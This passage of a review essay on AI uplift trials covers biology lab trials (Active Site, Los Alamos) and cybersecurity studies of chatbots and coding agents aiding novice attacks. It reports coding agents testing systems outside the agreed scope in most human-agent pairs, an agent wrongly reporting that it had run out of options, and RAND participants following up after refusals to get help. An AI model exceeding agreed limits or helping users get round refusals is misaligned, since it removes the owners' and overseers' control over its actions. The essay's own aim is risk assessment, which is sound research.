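The cell culture results fit the planning pathway best. Transcripts show that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for this task. Participants who succeeded with AI needed fewer attempts than those who succeeded without it, whereas they should have needed at least as many if AI had worked mainly by persuading people to keep trying. AI did not noticeably affect attendance either, as 64 people in each group came to at least 35 sessions. But more people in the AI group started the tasks, perhaps because they had a plan or because the work looked less daunting.

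The largest benefit was unexpectedly in cell culture, which depends on tacit knowledge such as sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that AI would add only 5 percentage points in cell culture and 27 in molecular cloning, where much of the work is done on a computer. The AI group was 14 points ahead in cell culture and 3 points behind in cloning.

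Within the Active Site trial, AI seemed to help more with physical work than with digital analysis. This complicates a common reading of the evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, for example, contrasts the trial with the much larger effect that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks, and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The quality of the model's advice may matter more than whether a task is done on a screen.

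The models often gave bad advice about cloning. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. AI seems to have helped people get started without giving them the specific knowledge they lacked.

Rodriguez and colleagues later found that the trial's measure of a correct request was misleading, because some people had asked for several alternatives, only some of which were right. Under the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made it look as though most had known what to do and failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their final attempt.

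| Where participants with AI ended up in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not complete the task | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 29 people who went to the bench with a workable plan, 41 per cent succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the 56 in the original coding. More people therefore ended with an unworkable plan than failed with a workable one. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 people had a workable plan but didn't complete the task. The new figures cover only each person's last attempt, so they may leave out good plans that people abandoned after failing to carry them out.

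Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the choices of the AI group but not the control group, so we can't tell whether the models' mistakes left people worse off than an internet search would have. But a measure the trial might have used as a mediator was wrong for 23 of the 56 people it marked as correct. Researchers relying on it could easily have attributed failures that began with bad advice to a lack of manual skill.

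Participants who used AI more didn't clearly do better. Those with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The researchers conclude that the results argue against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success, but the evidence for this is weak. In cell culture, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Heavy users may also have been the people who were struggling, which could hide a real benefit.

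Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe, so the control group may also have had access to some of the tacit knowledge they needed. The groups also reported similar workload and frustration, so there is no sign that AI made the work feel easier.

### Why these clues are not a mediation analysis

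The researchers randomized access to AI, but not how people used it, which tasks they attempted or whether they chose the right materials. A mediation analysis would require assuming that no hidden trait influenced both these intermediate steps and final success. Reasoning ability is an obvious candidate for such a trait, since participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture.

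The number of people who finished also suggests that some participants were better at the work than others. In the AI group, 12 people passed cloning and 14 passed virus production. In the control group, 14 passed cloning and nine passed virus production. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about four people in the whole trial would have passed both. At least nine did, since nine completed the core sequence. Differences in ability would therefore confound any comparison between participants who reached an early step and those who didn't, as diligence did in the bicycle trial.

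Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so any help with the first task gave more people a chance at the second. In the control group, about a fifth of those who passed cell culture also passed virus production. At the same rate, the AI group would have had about 11 successes instead of 14, so nearly half of its lead in virus production could have come from more people passing cell culture. This estimate assumes that those who passed cell culture were equally able in both groups, which would be false if AI helped some weaker participants pass.

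The researchers also released the tasks at different times and let people choose which to work on. Someone who spent weeks on cell culture had less time for cloning. A low success rate on one task might therefore reflect the help people received with another.

Nine finishers are also too few to divide the effect on the core sequence into parts. In cell culture, where successes were more common, the researchers found no clear sign that prior biology experience, prior use of language models, nonverbal reasoning or YouTube searches changed the effect of AI. But a trial of this size would probably miss all but very large differences, so these results don't show that everyone benefited equally.

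### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria.

Three of the five people with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. Almost all of the gap came from the second day, when three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the four people left in the control group. Everyone who got through the second day also completed the third.

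People who failed could try again. The paper reports that four of five with AI and three of five without had succeeded after two attempts. But it mentions only one further success in the control group on the second attempt, which would make that group's total two of five.

When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, for example with writing another prompt, while trying not to reveal the next step. Those who reached a dead end received brief guidance before a second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues provided this help so they could see as much of the procedure as possible, and they caution against treating the control group's success rate as what people could achieve unaided.

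Expert help matters even more in a study of pathways, because recognising that you are stuck and deciding what to ask are part of planning. An expert who improves a participant's prompt does some of that planning for them, and only participants with AI can get this help. The pilot may therefore show what AI can do for a novice who has an expert nearby.

The researchers also watched how people used AI. In early tests, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but most found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. These observations can't establish the size of an effect, but they show ways AI can hinder planning.

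### Independent segments

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the one before. Everyone then supplies data on every segment, and researchers can see where people fail. In the Los Alamos pilot, only four people reached the third day at the first attempt, too few to show whether AI affected that part of the work.

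Independent segments would also remove the problem with prerequisites in the Active Site trial. If everyone could attempt virus production regardless of their results in cell culture, random assignment would allow a fair comparison of the two groups on that task alone. The trial did set separate tasks with separate materials, but it kept some of the prerequisites.

Testing a procedure in segments is less realistic than testing it as a whole. A person who completes three segments with fresh materials each time hasn't shown that they could complete the whole procedure using their own earlier results. Small gains on each segment can also compound. If AI raised success from 50 to 60 per cent on each of three independent segments, the proportion completing all three would rise from 12.5 to 21.6 per cent. A trial that reported only the separate segments might make that improvement look modest.

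Nor would segments alone show whether people did better because they knew more, planned better or tried harder.

### Close description or larger trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer to record in detail what a few people do at each point in the procedure, to understand how uplift happens.

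Differences between people are a reason to randomize more of them, because random assignment balances the groups more closely as the sample grows. Close observation can't replace a comparison group. An observer who watched only the AI group would have seen 69 per cent of novices succeed at cell culture and might have attributed their success to AI, although 55 per cent of novices without AI also succeeded.

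METR argues for running large trials regularly, ideally every six months. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like Active Site's. Four new frontier models came out during that trial. Regular trials could instead test several models together and show whether quicker benchmark tests are a good guide to what people can do. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards later. Regular trials wouldn't be enough for an open-weight model.

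The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money, since the trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. METR also says that most costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward. But comparing models requires dividing participants among them, and the trial was already too small to detect a doubling of the odds with only one AI group.

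There is also a conflict over how difficult the task should be. Romero-Severson and colleagues want one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because an easier task leaves little room for AI to improve the results. Such a task works well if AI helps a lot, but if AI helps only slightly, hardly anyone in either group succeeds, as happened with Active Site's core sequence. Moderately difficult tasks are better for detecting a modest effect, and measuring partial progress can reveal some of the differences that completion rates on a very hard task miss.

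The strongest argument for close description comes from Active Site's own data. Rodriguez and colleagues read notebooks and transcripts and discovered that many people had taken the wrong materials to the bench, which neither the completion rates nor the original coding had revealed. But they had 77 people's records to read, and a control group of 76 in which others could make the same check. Researchers who study pathways need a large randomized trial with records detailed enough to describe individuals. METR acknowledges that finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of chat remains a practical problem.

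### Experienced scientists and newer models

No public randomized trial has yet tested AI assistance at the bench with experienced scientists, whose results could be quite different from those of novices. The Active Site researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, whereas experts can do both. METR recommends starting pilot studies now, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

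As in the written trials, more practised users might have got more out of the same models. Two-fifths of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, for example, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, so its results don't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

Active Site has been preparing a second trial with newer models, but no results are public yet. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, describes an expected dataset from a "2026 novice uplift study" with chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and measurements for each task. The possible projects it lists include an analysis of what drives uplift.

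Job advertisements give some idea of the design. Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician* offered eight-week laboratory posts from late September to 20 November 2026, at $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. In another version, Active Site told applicants that they would work alone, "with or without an AI". These posts appear to be places in the trial. If so, the bonus may leave AI less room to add motivation. Active Site also advertised for a *Summer Humanities Fellow*, seeking humanities graduates for similar work. These graduates would start with less background than the 2025 participants, so the two groups' success rates wouldn't be directly comparable.

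After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7 per cent of participants with AI to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent. That range equals about one person in a group of 77, so it reflects agreement among the forecasters rather than how precisely the result can be predicted. The forecast may also be too low. Of the 77 people with AI, 31 ended the cloning task with the wrong materials or method, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind those choices.

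## Cybersecurity trials and the shift from assistance to delegation

In the laboratory trials, people had to carry out every step by hand, however good the AI's advice was. Most of the work in a cyberattack happens on a computer, so an AI system that can run commands may do the work itself. Researchers usually study this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a practice system and prove it by finding hidden text called the flag. The earlier studies used a chatbot that gave advice, while several studies from 2026 used an agent, which carries out a series of steps and adjusts to the results.

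### Early studies with chatbots

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute worked with a security consultancy to assess whether language models made cyberattacks easier for novices. The technology news site Verdict reported that the models could help with some malicious tasks, such as inventing a convincing social media persona.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) measured uplift in 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each person spent an hour on one challenge without AI and then an hour on a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22 per cent more attack phases with the model, and experts completed 6 per cent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

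Even the novices' small gain may have come from practice rather than the model, because everyone worked without it first. Some novices said that the model reduced their mental effort and helped them learn faster. One expert found it good at weighing next steps but poor at identifying specific weaknesses to exploit, which suggests that it helped more with planning than with knowledge. These are only the impressions of people who knew they were testing their employer's product.

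Developers have published few human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an index of seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic's biology trial. It doesn't count Meta's study.

### The RAND trial

The institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), commissioned a larger trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. They included novices and technical users, some of whom had some background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and half had no AI. All participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a sequence of questions that together made up a complete attack.

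Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical users. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical users were 1.4 times as fast. Aguirre and colleagues describe the effects on completion as generally not statistically significant, and the differences in speed weren't significant either.

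The trial was too small to measure these differences precisely. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 18-point effect could run from about −4 to 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical users would be even less certain, with a margin of error of up to about 30 points. The speed figures are also limited because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they were probably slower than the rest, which would make the speedup look smaller than it was.

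The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half the AI group had at least one request refused, and a fifth of the whole group had to follow up three or more times. The RAND trial therefore measured the effect of models that sometimes refused to help, whereas the Active Site trial came closer to measuring what the models could do.

### Getting started and carrying on

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift on every task. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue.

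That explanation combines three pathways with different implications. A novice may have lacked a basic fact, had no idea where to begin, or found the task too daunting to attempt. An assistant could help with any of these on the first question, so a higher score there doesn't show which one mattered.

The pattern may also have arisen simply because too few novices got far enough along a chain for AI to make a visible difference on the later questions. Letting everyone attempt each segment separately, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend for laboratory work, would help researchers tell whether AI gave little help on later questions or too few novices reached them.

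### Measuring understanding separately

The cybersecurity study that comes closest to measuring the knowledge pathway tested reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each to analyse, with AI assistance for one of them, chosen at random. Each person wrote an explanation of each program, and two researchers marked it for understanding from 0 to 8.

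Basque and colleagues measured performance by dividing each score by the time taken. Novices scored about 0.07 points a minute with AI and 0.04 without it, an increase of 98 per cent based on the unrounded scores. Experts gained little from AI. Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

Unlike most uplift trials, this one has a measure of understanding for people with and without AI. But a higher rate could mean that novices worked faster, not that they understood more. Novices could also have repeated the AI's explanation without understanding it, and one expert in the study worried that they would come to rely on the tool this way.

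Records of how people worked offer some evidence about this. Participants who gave more of the program's parts descriptive names by hand tended to understand it better, but names the AI inserted had no such relationship with understanding. People also did better when they read an AI summary and then renamed something themselves. AI may help most when people think through its answers. Alternatively, diligent people may both rename more and understand more, which is the same problem as in the bicycle trial.

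AI also misled some participants. Three described a nonexistent security flaw that the AI had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the relevant parts of the program.

Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people who used AI to spot phishing emails or network intrusions. They performed better at both tasks, raising fewer false alarms about phishing and missing fewer intrusions. The AI's tone and how definite it sounded also influenced whether users trusted it and changed their decisions, so AI can change a person's confidence without giving them better grounds for it.

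### Agents attempt the same challenges

After RAND's trial ended in January 2026, its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that the agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity and intervened mainly when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install the software can now carry out attacks that were beyond non-experts in 2025.

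That is a large change for the challenges RAND used, because almost nobody with a chatbot had completed the harder ones in eight hours. But the follow-up was not a second uplift trial, because no novices took part. Novices may not install an agent correctly, notice that it has stalled or recognise that it has finished. In biology, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI sometimes scored well below the same models working alone. At least one run in the cybersecurity follow-up also didn't start from scratch, because the model saved time by building on progress that another model had already made on the same system.

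The two RAND studies differ in both the models and how people used them, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting the AI act. A live contest at an American university separates these effects more clearly. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 contestants an AI assistant for 24 hours and ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges, using models the contestants also had access to.

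The top agent would have come second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost under $100. Two others would have placed third and fifth. These three were the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, each allowed up to three attempts per challenge. The top agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it used the weakest model, so delegation seems to have worked only when the model was good enough.

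Models of that standard are becoming easier to obtain. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months.

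Even so, the agents faced easier conditions than a real attacker would. In capture-the-flag challenges, nobody tries to detect the intruder or shut them out, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attacks alone don't measure.

### How delegation changes the pathway question

An agent can complete a task without relying on its user's knowledge or planning. If it succeeds regardless of what the user knows, Y(1, M(1)) equals Y(1, M(0)) in the earlier notation. The indirect effect through knowledge is then zero, and all of the uplift would be counted as direct in a mediation analysis.

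Researchers would still need to test the agent alone before attributing that direct effect to delegation. They also can't assume that pathways found with chatbots apply to agents, even on the same task. A novice in RAND's trial had to understand a chatbot's advice well enough to act on it, but one using an agent may only have to describe the goal.

Motivation is harder to bypass because someone still has to decide to begin, but that person may need much less of it. Supervising software for an hour is a smaller commitment than struggling with an unfamiliar subject for eight hours, so an agent could lead more people to try even if it didn't make them more confident.

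The evidence so far suggests that prior skill still affects the results people get with AI agents, which it would not if delegation were complete. In a three-day contest, the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box says beginners may be unable to check an agent's work or direct it well.

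In the RAND trial and in Basque and colleagues' study, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more. Task difficulty could explain the difference, since experts have little room to improve on easy tasks and novices can fail very hard ones even with help. The contest is also weaker evidence because Hack The Box doesn't describe assigning AI at random, so the elite teams that used agents may have been stronger to begin with. The company also has a commercial interest in training people to use AI.

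### What the person still contributes

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of penetration testing, in which organisations pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them by experience. They gave a coding agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair, while the other worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours to test the same practice network, and the researchers also ran the agent once by itself. Experts checked each reported weakness and scored it by severity.

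| Result | Without AI | With the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 people | 13 of 20 people | No |
| Tested systems outside the agreed scope | 2 of 20 people | 15 of 20 people | Yes |

The person with the agent had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. As with Anthropic's virology protocols, delegation could explain the whole improvement, because the agent alone scored higher than the average person using it. But the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

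In its single run without a person, the agent did not get past the network's outer layer, whereas 13 of the 20 people using it did. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI can go further together than either can alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because even if the agent alone had the same chance of success as the people using it, it would fail about a third of the time.

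In the logs, all 20 people began by handing the agent the whole task, but together they intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes per person. Nearly half of these interventions told the agent what to do next. About a fifth restricted or stopped it, 17 per cent gave it information, and fewer than 4 per cent corrected an error. People were mostly contributing to planning. However, the agent continued in the same direction after two-thirds of the interventions, so many of them may have made little difference.

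Some interventions clearly mattered. One participant told the agent to keep looking after it reported that it had run out of options, and it later reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A user's persistence can still affect the result when an agent does the technical work, and a pessimistic report from the agent can discourage the user. People also redirected the agent when it got stuck. When it worked alone, it kept investigating a system that led no further, but one participant moved it from that system to another and made progress.

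Of the 13 people who reached the internal network with the agent, 12 got in the same way. Three people reached it without AI, and two of them used a route that nobody with the agent managed to exploit. Relying on one model may therefore narrow the range of attacks people try, even though it makes them more successful on average.

A malicious user would not need everything a professional tester contributes. Testers must stay within the limits their client has set, and many of the interventions that restricted the agent may have been meant to keep it within those limits. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 85 per cent said they would keep a person involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Nearly two-thirds of those gave control of risks and boundaries as a reason. An attacker could ignore the agreed limits, but might still have to restrain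 the agent to avoid detection.

How well people direct an AI system also depends on their skill with it. Before the university contest, most contestants said they would work with the assistant by trial and error, but during it they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. Tang and colleagues found that experienced AI users succeeded in 62 per cent of their tasks and inexperienced ones in 27 per cent. Experts in the subject did well partly because they told the assistant their theories and observations. One complete beginner asked the assistant question after question to learn the missing concepts, and finished second among those with no experience.

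These comparisons rely on contestants' own ratings of their skill, and every contestant had AI, so the study can't measure uplift. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which reviews several years of training contests, notes that when people and AI work together, it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the model or from the person's skill in using it.

Human effort can also improve defensive work. When AISI used agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, it got more conclusive results from methods that involved its staff more.

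### Fast feedback and work that needs hands

Contestants in Tang and colleagues' study typically took 23 seconds to run a command the assistant suggested and return the output, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought the contestants were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. An AI agent can run commands and read the output itself, so it doesn't need a person in that role.

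A novice in a laboratory also carries out the AI's instructions and reports the results, but this takes skill because they have to perform the step properly, notice what matters and describe it accurately. They may then wait days to find out whether it worked, whereas an agent can fail and try again many times in an hour.

Fast feedback also reduces the time lost to bad advice. A novice who takes the wrong materials to the bench, as many did in the Active Site trial, may lose days, but a command that doesn't work usually fails at once. Yet the agent in Yu and colleagues' study spent its time on an unproductive system, because feedback on each attempt didn't show that the whole direction was wrong.

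The results on delegation are therefore most relevant to the parts of biology that people do on a computer, such as writing protocols.

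## Confidence, effort and motive: surveys, trial behaviour and records of real misuse

An AI agent can do most of the technical work in a cyberattack, but somebody still has to want the attack and start the agent. People use "motivation" to mean several things, and AI could change one of them without changing the others.

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a task. Effort is how hard they work at it, and persistence is whether they try again after failing. Willingness to start is whether they attempt the task at all, and intent to harm is the wish for a harmful result. A rider may be sure they can straighten a buckled wheel but never try, and we cannot infer from either fact whether they would sabotage someone else's bicycle.

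Researchers running a trial with paid volunteers can measure confidence and effort fairly well by asking people how confident they are and counting their hours and attempts. They can measure willingness to start only partly, because everyone in a trial has already agreed to take part. If the tasks are optional, researchers can see which ones people begin.

Uplift trials can't observe intent to harm. Volunteers know that the task is harmless and take part for pay or out of curiosity, and no ethics committee would let researchers try to make them malicious. Intent is also too rare to turn up by chance. If one person in 100,000 wanted to cause mass harm, a trial the size of Active Site's (153 people) would have about one chance in 650 of including one. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that uplift estimates therefore depend on how well the incentives and task framing reproduce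 an attacker's behaviour. Pay can make a volunteer as persistent as an attacker, but the trial still can't show whether AI would have led someone to become an attacker.

### What Active Site asked its participants

In the eight-week laboratory trial, where AI did not raise the completion rate, participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire every day for each task they had worked on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the average scores for the first and last weeks.

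| Rating | Internet alone, week 1 | Internet alone, week 8 | With AI, week 1 | With AI, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Own performance | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Effort and frustration ratings were identical in the two groups in the first week. By the last week the AI group's ratings were slightly lower, by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers describe the two groups as similar, which is fair for these ratings.

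Participants' ratings of their own performance are harder to interpret. In the first week, the groups differed by 0.8 points, about half a standard deviation. A high score means poor performance in the usual form of the questionnaire, but the paper doesn't state which way its scale ran, so AI users may have felt they were doing either better or worse than the control group.

The researchers also asked both groups about AI in weeks 2 and 8. Between the two surveys, the AI group's belief that AI was helping them fell, while the control group's belief that it would have helped them rose significantly. Since frustration and effort were similar in both groups, the researchers attribute the AI users' disappointment to the limits of the models and not to the difficulty of the work. That is plausible, given how much bad advice the models gave about cloning. The control group knew only its own failures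 without AI and had to guess how much an assistant would have helped.

Neither belief reliably shows how much AI helped. The AI group came to think less of AI during a trial in which it probably helped them a little, and no participant could know how they would have done in the other group. The question was also about the tool, not participants' confidence in themselves, which can rise even as their confidence in the tool falls.

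Participants rated workload only for the tasks they had worked on, so someone who found virus production too daunting to attempt left no rating for it. More people in the AI group started the tasks. If the assistant had encouraged some hesitant people to start, the AI group's average would include their ratings, while similar people in the control group would have left none. The ratings also describe how hard a day's work felt, so they don't show whether someone would have kept going for another month.

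Active Site did measure self-efficacy, but its questionnaire asked about people's general belief in their abilities, not about laboratory work, so it provides little evidence about this pathway. The groups averaged 3.8 and 3.9 on a five-point scale. The paper treats these scores as a baseline, but participants completed the surveys at the fifth session, after random assignment and the start of laboratory work. AI could therefore already have affected the scores, and the paper reports no later measurement to compare them with. The JOBS II researchers, by contrast, measured confidence in the specific task after the workshops.

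### Expecting AI to help

People who know they have AI may try harder because they expect it to help. Such expectancy effects can also reduce effort, since someone who believes the assistant is brilliant may relax and check less.

In Active Site's baseline surveys, the control group, which worked without AI, rated its usefulness at 4.0 out of 5, and the group working with AI rated it 3.8. Missing out on a tool they thought valuable could have discouraged the control participants, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was. There is no sign that this happened, since attendance was the same in both groups.

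Zhang and colleagues list expectancy as a limitation of their own trial and explain that no placebo exists for a language model. A researcher can't easily give people a chatbot that seems to help but doesn't. A placebo is possible for a simpler tool. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did this three times in random order, once with no claim about the mouse, once believing that predictive AI was correcting their movements, and once believing that AI was adjusting the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the claims convincing.

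The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but they did not become measurably faster or more accurate, and they didn't find the work easier. von Felten and colleagues note that some earlier placebo experiments found faster reactions and others found no change. Their study could detect only medium or larger effects, and clicking on targets for a few minutes requires little persistence. Expectations might matter more over eight weeks of failed experiments. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that higher expectations improve performance.

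Researchers can treat expectancy as bias if they want to know how good the model's advice is, or as part of real use if they want to know what happens when people get access to the model. Paskov and colleagues add that comparisons between studies are unreliable when the studies present AI to participants differently. Active Site did not let its assessors know who had AI, which prevents the assessors' hopes from affecting the scores, but participants' hopes can still affect the results.

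It makes sense for misuse studies to keep expectancy effects in their results, because an attacker's confidence in the assistant is part of the threat. But a volunteer's confidence may differ from an attacker's. After training, Active Site's AI users received some of the best models available from people running a scientific study, which gave them a strong reason to trust the models.

### Does AI make people more confident?

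AI assistance usually raises confidence, though the research is clearer about confidence in an answer than about self-efficacy. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were more confident throughout, and language models also rated their written responses as more confident by 33 percentage points (confidence interval 12 to 52). The same analysis found that frustration rose by 39 points. Active Site's participants reported no such increase, so the effect may depend on the task or on whether researchers ask people how they feel or infer it from their notes.

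Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Both groups in Zhang and colleagues' study were badly overconfident, but the AI group was somewhat better calibrated. When people said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45 per cent of the time and those without it about 35 per cent.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested people's logical reasoning with questions from the American law school admission test. Renstrom (2026), in a commentary for the radio station WBUR, reports that in the first of two studies AI users scored about three points higher out of 20 than people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, about 500 people took part across the two studies, and the researchers offered extra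 pay for accurate self-assessment.

Two educational studies found no such harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, people in all five conditions underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI assistance, but the differences between conditions were not significant. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of statistics students, 33 per cent of those without AI were overconfident, compared with 19 per cent of those with unrestricted AI and 21 per cent of those with guided AI use.

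The study with law school questions tested whether people could judge answers they had produced with AI. The statistics students instead judged their own understanding, which the researchers compared with how they performed without help. Someone can be realistic about their own knowledge and still trust an AI's answer too much.

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, draw a similar distinction from a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used AI. Workers who were confident in their own ability, or in their ability to judge the output, seemed to evaluate it more actively, whereas confidence in the AI seemed to replace evaluation. These are associations in self-reported data, but they suggest that a single question about "confidence" could combine two opposite tendencies. An attacker with more confidence in their own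 judgement might catch the assistant's mistakes, while one with more confidence in the assistant might act on them.

There is little direct evidence that AI raises self-efficacy. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) describes a pilot in which people with full AI assistance scored 20 points higher for confidence in their writing than people with none. However, the first group had four people and the second had two, and the confidence interval includes zero.

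### Effort and persistence

The best experiments on persistence suggest that people give up less while they have AI and more once they lose it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Participants in the AI group could use GPT-5 for most of the session. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

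| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: earlier AI / no AI | Skipped: earlier AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference in skipping because Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The gap was significant in the reading experiment. The fall in unaided performance is therefore better established than the fall in persistence.

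In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants later skipped 13 per cent of the problems, compared with 5 per cent for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted quick answers may have been less patient to begin with, although the two groups had skipped problems at similar rates before they had AI.

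An attacker would probably keep the assistant, so the period with AI matters more for misuse than the period without it. Participants skipped fewer problems while they had the assistant. But the researchers had given it each solution in advance, and a participant could get the answer by typing one word. Completing a problem that way takes hardly any persistence, so the lower skip rate in these experiments may reflect delegation rather than motivation.

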